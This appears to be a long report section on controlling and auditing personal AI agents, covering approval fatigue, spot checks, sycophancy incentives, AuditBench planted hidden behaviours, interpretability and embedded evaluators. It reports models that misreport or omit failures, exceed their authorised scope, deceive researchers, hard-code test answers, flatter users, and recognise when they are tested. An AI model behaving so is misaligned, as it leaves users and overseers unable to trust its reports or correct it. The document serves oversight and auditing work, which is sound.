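The simplest control is to withhold access. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data* (2026) that he would love the help but doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details. For users who do grant access, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists ways to follow a dot's work, a separate check before it acts, and Custom Rules, which hold the user's preferences about what it may do. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

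Some limits apply automatically. When a Dots agent researches something nobody asked for, its tools are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything in connected apps, according to TechSpot. The approval screen for a purchase shows the items and the total (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

These controls are better at catching misunderstanding than disloyalty.

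| Control | Misunderstanding it can catch | Disloyalty it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| User-set rules | Anything that breaks a stated limit, such as a 6 a.m. departure | Only steering that breaks a rule |
| Approval | A wrong date, city or total | Very little, if the user sees only the chosen option |
| Activity record | A wrong turn partway through a job | A cheaper option that the assistant found and dropped, if the record includes it |
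| Separate check | An action outside the user's request | Steering, if the check looks for it and can see the alternatives |

If an assistant took "Washington" to mean the state and found a flight to Seattle, the traveller would notice on the approval screen. But a $450 ticket chosen for its commission would look normal there, because the screen doesn't show the $400 ticket. The activity record could show that the assistant opened the cheaper fare and didn't offer it, but someone would still have to read the record and ask why. A separate check could read it automatically, but a company that earned the commission would have little reason to make its own check look for steering.

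An approval can also cover more than the user has in mind. Once a user lets a ChatGPT dot sign in to a website, it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login without seeing what the dot will do with it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its protections reduce but don't remove the risk from hidden instructions on web pages.

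### What happens when people approve everything

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, and describes how people stop paying attention after many such prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because users should approve most requests if most are harmless. Anthropic later ran an experiment that gives better evidence of how carefully people use approvals.

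*Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve an obviously dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Their rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which judges each action without asking the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

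The testers were working in a test environment, so they may have cared less than they would about their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make the classifier the default, a change it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But the result was similar in flagged sessions from real accounts, where seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't clearly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from differences between the users who chose each one.

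People seem to read a whole proposal more carefully than a request to approve a single step. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it submitted, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of them probably rejected plans because they had changed their minds, but the difference suggests that a traveller would exercise more control by approving an itinerary than by approving each click. It doesn't suggest that a classifier could replace the traveller's judgement about the itinerary, because recognising an overpriced flight is quite different from recognising a command that deletes a database.

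### How much a spot check finds

Users can also let the assistant work and review a sample afterwards. Suppose it takes 200 actions a week, two of them bad, and the user reviews ten at random. The chance that the sample contains neither bad action is

(190/200) × (189/199) ≈ 0.902

so the user has about a 10% chance of seeing either one. For an even chance they would have to review 59 actions, and for a 90% chance, 137. If they keep reviewing ten a week, they will need seven weeks for an even chance of having seen at least one, and by then the assistant will have taken 14 bad actions.

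A user may also see a bad action and not recognise it. If the user recognised bad actions only as often as Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the weekly chance of catching one would fall from 10% to about 1.4%. The real chance is probably higher, since reading a record at leisure is easier than answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

Spot checks do work for common faults. If 20 of the 200 actions were bad, the same ten reviews would include at least one of them 66% of the time. Users can also choose which kinds of action to review. If both bad actions were among the 20 that cost money, a user who reviewed ten of those 20 would find at least one bad action 76% of the time, but would find neither if both were in the user's email instead.

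### When the assistant's report is wrong

These calculations assume that the user can tell from the record what the assistant did. A log that the software generates automatically may be reliable, but most people will read the assistant's own summary. If the summary is false or leaves something out, reviewing more summaries won't help much.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over concerns about deceptive behaviour. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. TechSpot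 calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the release as scrapped.

Overstepping is worse when the assistant also misreports what it did, because the user then lacks the evidence needed to correct it. Jain described the model as more persistent at completing tasks, which most users would welcome if they could rely on its account of how it completed them.

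An assistant that behaves better doesn't necessarily report problems more reliably. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, though that doesn't show that the same instructions would work for other tasks, such as booking travel.

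An assistant can mislead its user by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. If the traveller asks for the lowest fare on three websites and one won't load, the assistant can truthfully report "the lowest fare I found was $410", and the traveller will assume it covers all three. The traveller can check payments and bookings against records the assistant doesn't write, such as a bank statement or the airline's confirmation, but these won't show that a website didn't load.

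Users can test for this kind of candour by asking the assistant to use a file that doesn't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the failure 77.8% of the time when its search tool was broken. A model that hid failures at that rate would have only about a 1% chance of admitting them three times in a row. One that hid them 3% of the time would have a 91% chance, so three admissions would rule out only a model that hides failures often.

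### When users check only what surprises them

Most people accept an answer that fits what they already thought and look up one that doesn't. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proves that this habit can make flattery the best policy for a company that wants its model to look reliable, even if nobody rewards agreement.

Suppose a user thinks their flat is worth $400,000 and tells the assistant so. The assistant's own evidence points to $500,000, but that evidence is noisy, so an honest estimate falls somewhere between. In the model, the true value θ follows a bell curve around the user's belief μ₀, and the honest answer is

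μ₀ + β(s − μ₀)

where s is what the assistant's evidence indicates and β, between 0 and 1, measures how precise that evidence is. The company advertises a high precision, β_H, but on this topic the assistant may have only a lower one, β_L. The user doesn't know which they are dealing with. With the values that Cheng and Reshidi use in their illustration, 0.97 and 0.3, a model as good as advertised would answer $497,000 and the weaker one, if honest, $430,000.

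The company decides in advance how the weaker model turns its honest estimate into an answer, and the user knows this policy. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible, on average, that the model is as good as advertised. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's belief than the honest estimate is, which here means below $430,000, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

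In this model, honesty is never the company's best strategy, however the user checks. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company does best by exaggerating, because precise sources give bolder answers and exaggeration makes the weaker AI model look like a precise source.

| Share of answers checked | Best answer for the company |
|---|---|
| None | $454,000 |
| A quarter | $436,000 |
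| All | $432,000 |

Checking surprising answers more often changes the calculation. A check hurts the weaker model even when it has been honest, because its estimates tend to land farther from the truth. Each check on an honest answer lowers the user's log odds that the model is as good as advertised by an average of

D₀ = ½ [ (1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H) − 1 − ln((1 − β_L)/(1 − β_H)) ]

or about 9.6 with these numbers, which is a severe loss of reputation. Answers near the user's belief attract fewer checks, so the company gains by moving answers towards it.

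Whether that gain outweighs the pull towards exaggeration depends on how steeply checking rises with surprise. Let α(d) be the probability that the user checks an answer at distance d from their belief, and let Y be how far an answer from a model as good as advertised departs from that belief. If α is smooth and never falls as d grows, every best policy is sycophantic for some answers whenever

E[e^(−D₀(α(|Y|) − α(0)))] < √(β_L/β_H)

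In the illustration, the left side of the condition is about 0.23 and the right side about 0.56, so the condition holds easily. If the user's uncertainty about the flat's value has a standard deviation of $100,000, they check about 2% of answers that differ from their belief by $10,000, 15% at $30,000 and nearly 25% beyond $60,000. The best policy then shifts about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user's belief and exaggerates the rest. By a further theorem, every best policy becomes sycophantic throughout any fixed range where checking rises with surprise, once the advertised precision is high enough.

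The proofs assume that a check reveals the exact truth and that the company's policy never reverses the order of the assistant's estimates. They show only what would benefit a company, and Cheng and Reshidi have no evidence that any company trains its models this way. In their theoretical model, flattery fades both when the assistant is nearly as good as advertised and when it knows almost nothing about the topic, so the amount of flattery doesn't reliably show how weak an assistant is.

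Cheng and Reshidi conclude that "no way of checking makes the model honest", and they don't offer users a better method. They also conclude that checking every answer equally often only replaces flattery with exaggeration. Their formula suggests, however, that the exaggeration can be small. In the example, it shrinks to $6,000 when the user checks a quarter of answers at random.

The theorem also depends on the assistant knowing what the user expects. A user who asks what the flat is worth without mentioning $400,000 makes it harder for the assistant to shift its estimate towards that figure. This precaution is easy, but it works less well with an assistant that has read a year of the user's email and may have seen the figure there.

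## Outside audits for hidden objectives

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developers or users did not intend. Someone who books four flights a year can't tell bad luck from a biased assistant, but an outside auditor can send the same assistant thousands of requests and, if the company cooperates, also examine its training data and internal activity.

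When auditors find nothing wrong with a commercial assistant, either the assistant is fine or the auditors missed something. To measure how good audits are, researchers build a known fault into models, give the models to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it.

### Planting an objective and looking for it

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. For example, an assistant might learn which phrases a preference model overrates and put them in every answer. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart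 and colleagues, 2026).

One technique from that experiment is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that hides something when it answers as an assistant may still produce the kind of user message it saw in training, which gives the auditor a clue.

The three-out-of-four result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one fault, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

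### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit from scratch any number of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Several would matter to the user of a personal assistant, such as always flattering the user, agreeing with users who are wrong, trying to make them emotionally attached, and inserting self-promotion into summaries.

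The researchers used two methods to train models to show each of the 14 behaviours. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers also made a less and a more secretive version of each model, for a total of 56 models. None of them readily admitted to its behaviour.

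The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
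|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied situations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the target must use for its reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A way of pushing the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second model writes up to 100 inputs at a time and collects the target's responses, without looking inside the target. When the investigator had to write those inputs itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, partly because it never used the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. So a lot of the improvement came from searching thoroughly.

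Tools that read or altered internal activity helped with only some models. For the less secretive models trained on documents, the success rate was 40.2% with ordinary chat and averaged 46.9% with the five internal tools. For the less secretive models trained on demonstrations, it was about 34% with or without the tools. For the more secretive models, it averaged nearly four points lower with the internal tools than with ordinary chat. A tool can mislead the investigator, and the models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

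The averages hide some large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one version of this model, audits using ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that picks out recognisable themes in the model's internal activity raised that to 8, and another that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. Two of the best black-box tools reached 15.

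Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the model had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another.

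### What the success rates leave out

Audit success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model as on the tool. Among models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the less secretive ones and 82.6% on the more secretive ones. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. The tool has the target continue a text, which may suit a model that learned its behaviour from texts describing it. The more secretive models trained on demonstrations were the hardest to audit. Across all tools, the investigator found their hidden behaviour in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

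Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models a future commercial model would resemble. An assistant that favoured commissions would probably have learned to do so from examples or rewards rather than from documents about its own bias, so the lower figures may be the better guide. But the investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might find much more.

Repeating the audit would improve on the 22.2% success rate by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every run independently had that chance of success, ten runs would succeed at least once 92% of the time. But the average combines behaviours the investigator finds often with others it hardly ever finds, and repetition does little for the second group. Ten runs would also produce 100 guesses. The judging model in the experiment could check guesses against the correct answer, but an auditor of a real assistant would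 not have that answer.

The success rates also don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The investigator worked on the premise that there was something to find, and it wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 assistants have a hidden bias, and that an audit detects 58% of them but also flags 20% of the clean ones. The audit would flag 29 biased assistants and 190 clean ones.

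| | Audit reports a bias | Audit reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 biased assistants | 29 | 21 |
| 950 clean assistants | 190 | 760 |

Only 29 of the 219 accusations, or 13%, would be correct. A clean report would lower the chance that an assistant is biased from 5% to 2.7%, which is useful but not conclusive. The 5% and the 20% false-alarm rate are invented, and a lower false-alarm rate would make accusations far more credible. Until someone measures that rate, we can't know how likely an audit's accusation is to be correct.

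Auditors can follow up an accusation, though, which is much easier than making the right guess themselves. One of the models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The investigator saw internal features about the format of programming problems, which was a good lead, but it asked general questions about puzzles and never guessed what the model was doing. If somebody had suggested the right guess, testing the model on a few impossible problems would probably have confirmed it.

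Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. The researchers added each one through brief training with no other purpose, which can leave a clear trace inside the model. An objective that develops gradually over long training may be more diffuse.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers who study how neural networks work internally have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms to work likely to help safety within 18 months. Smith (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

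One reason for the change is that auditors may soon learn less from what models write. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an assistant considered a commission without mentioning it, monitors that read its reasoning would miss this.

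*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for turning a language model's internal activity into sentences. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers. The method starts with two copies of a model. One copy describes the list in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original list, so the description has to contain information about the original.

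In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators that had these descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic also used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

However, training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, and a description can help to rebuild the numbers while misleading readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. If a description mentioned a commission while an assistant was choosing a flight, an auditor should treat it as a reason to run more tests, not as proof of a hidden objective.

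Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that test behaviour alone can't distinguish two objectives that lead to different behaviour only when signs of testing are absent. Internal activity is therefore useful further evidence, because it can reveal that a model recognised a test without saying so. It still doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result. Models' awareness of tests seems to be a growing problem, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

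Anthropic already bases monitors of its models on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

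### What the companies let auditors see

All the internal tools, and some of the black-box ones, require more access than a customer has. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model may do damage inside the company long before release, some risks depend on the company's own procedures, and the finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

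METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

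Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

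OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements from the parties quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

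| Auditor at OpenAI | Main question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess |
| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of the model at different stages, transcripts and monitoring records | Independent, under OpenAI's general terms |
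| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do models' internals show during training? | Its researchers and software inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce says its access isn't "employee-like". It takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends and decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

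Apollo Research negotiated similar rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes all four auditors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work could still make the models safer, but a contractor's report to its client gives the public less independent evidence.

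Good access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the result, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help rival developers. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

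METR can also publicly disagree with the company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In this review, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

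Auditors need methods as well as access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

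### Audits for developers and audits for users

These arrangements are mostly about whether a company can control its own models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend. METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up the company's research. None of this work tests whether an assistant does what its user wants, such as finding the best flight.

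The distinction makes no difference for many faults. A model that deceives its developer about what it has done can hardly be trusted to tell a traveller the truth about it. Transluce will examine tests for deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both say in writing that they want their models to serve people's real interests, so a model that works against its user will often also depart from its developer's intentions.

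But suppose a company wants its assistant to favour merchants who pay it a fee, and trains it to do so. The assistant then has only the objectives its developer intended. An auditor who compared its behaviour with the company's instructions would find that they matched, even though the traveller paid $50 too much for a ticket. The same would be true of an assistant that flatters people because its maker wants them to come back.

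The planted-behaviour experiments show that the same search for hidden behaviours works whether a model is judged by its developer's intentions or its users'. All 56 models in AuditBench behaved as the people who trained them wanted. The behaviours were hidden only from the investigator, which could look for flattery or favouritism without asking whether the developer approved. An audit for users would need to answer a different question and have permission to publish the result.

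### Paired requests that differ only in who benefits

An auditor could test for steering by giving an assistant the same request twice and changing only who gains from the choice. Suppose a traveller can choose between two equally good flights, one for $400 and one for $450. In one version, the airline selling the $450 flight pays the assistant's company a commission, and in the other it doesn't. The auditor creates 1,000 such pairs, with different routes and travellers but always a $50 difference in price, and counts how often the assistant recommends each flight in each version.

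| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Cheaper flight recommended both times | 850 |
| Dearer flight recommended both times | 50 |
| Dearer flight only when it pays a commission | 70 |
| Dearer flight only when it doesn't | 30 |

The test relies on the 100 pairs in which the recommendation changed. If the commission had no effect, random variation should split them about evenly, and the chance of 70 or more changing towards the flight that pays the commission would be about 1 in 25,000. The commission raises the share of cases in which the assistant recommends the more expensive flight from 8% to 12%, which costs travellers an average of $2 a booking. No traveller would notice that, but across a million bookings a day it adds up to $2 million a day.

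This design avoids much of the difficulty of knowing what the user wants, because a hidden payment to someone else gives the traveller no reason to prefer the more expensive flight. The wealth experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues were also a paired audit, but their gaps are harder to interpret because wealth can be a clue to what a user prefers.

Pairs of prompts can also test for flattery. An auditor could describe an unpaid loan between two brothers, once as the lender and once as the borrower, keeping the facts the same. If the assistant says the user is right both times, it is siding with whoever is asking. The investigator in AuditBench used much the same approach when it compared how a model treated staff from different AI companies.

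The method finds only differences within pairs, so an assistant that gave everyone equally poor advice would pass. The 50 pairs in which the assistant recommended the more expensive flight both times may reflect some other fault, such as a general preference for expensive tickets, which varying the commission would never detect.

The auditor also has to change the commission wherever it enters the system. If it appears in the assistant's instructions, editing the text is enough. But the commission may affect a separate program that ranks flights before the model sees them, in which case the auditor would need the company's help to test the whole product. The commission may also have affected training. If the company had rewarded completed sales for a year, the assistant might have learned to favour certain airlines, and removing the current commission would not change that. To detect this,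 the auditor would need records of what training rewarded, or copies of the model from before and after that training.

Requests from invented travellers may also be recognisable as tests, so auditors should use requests from real users who have agreed to share them. Before accusing anyone, the auditors should try their method on copies of an assistant with a planted commission bias and on untouched copies, without knowing which are which. This would show how often the method raises false alarms, which can't be worked out from AuditBench's success rates.

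A company could reasonably redact customer data from the auditor's report. But its fee agreements with merchants are also confidential, and the traveller would need to know about those. Apollo Research secured the right that OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. That right would help only partly here, because the same sentence might state both the finding and the confidential figure. An agreement for an audit on users' behalf would have to establish beforehand that the auditor can always publish the size and direction of any steering, even if the merchants' names stay secret.

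It would also have to provide for repeat tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI added shopping to dots less than two months after launching them, so an audit from launch week would have had no purchases to examine.
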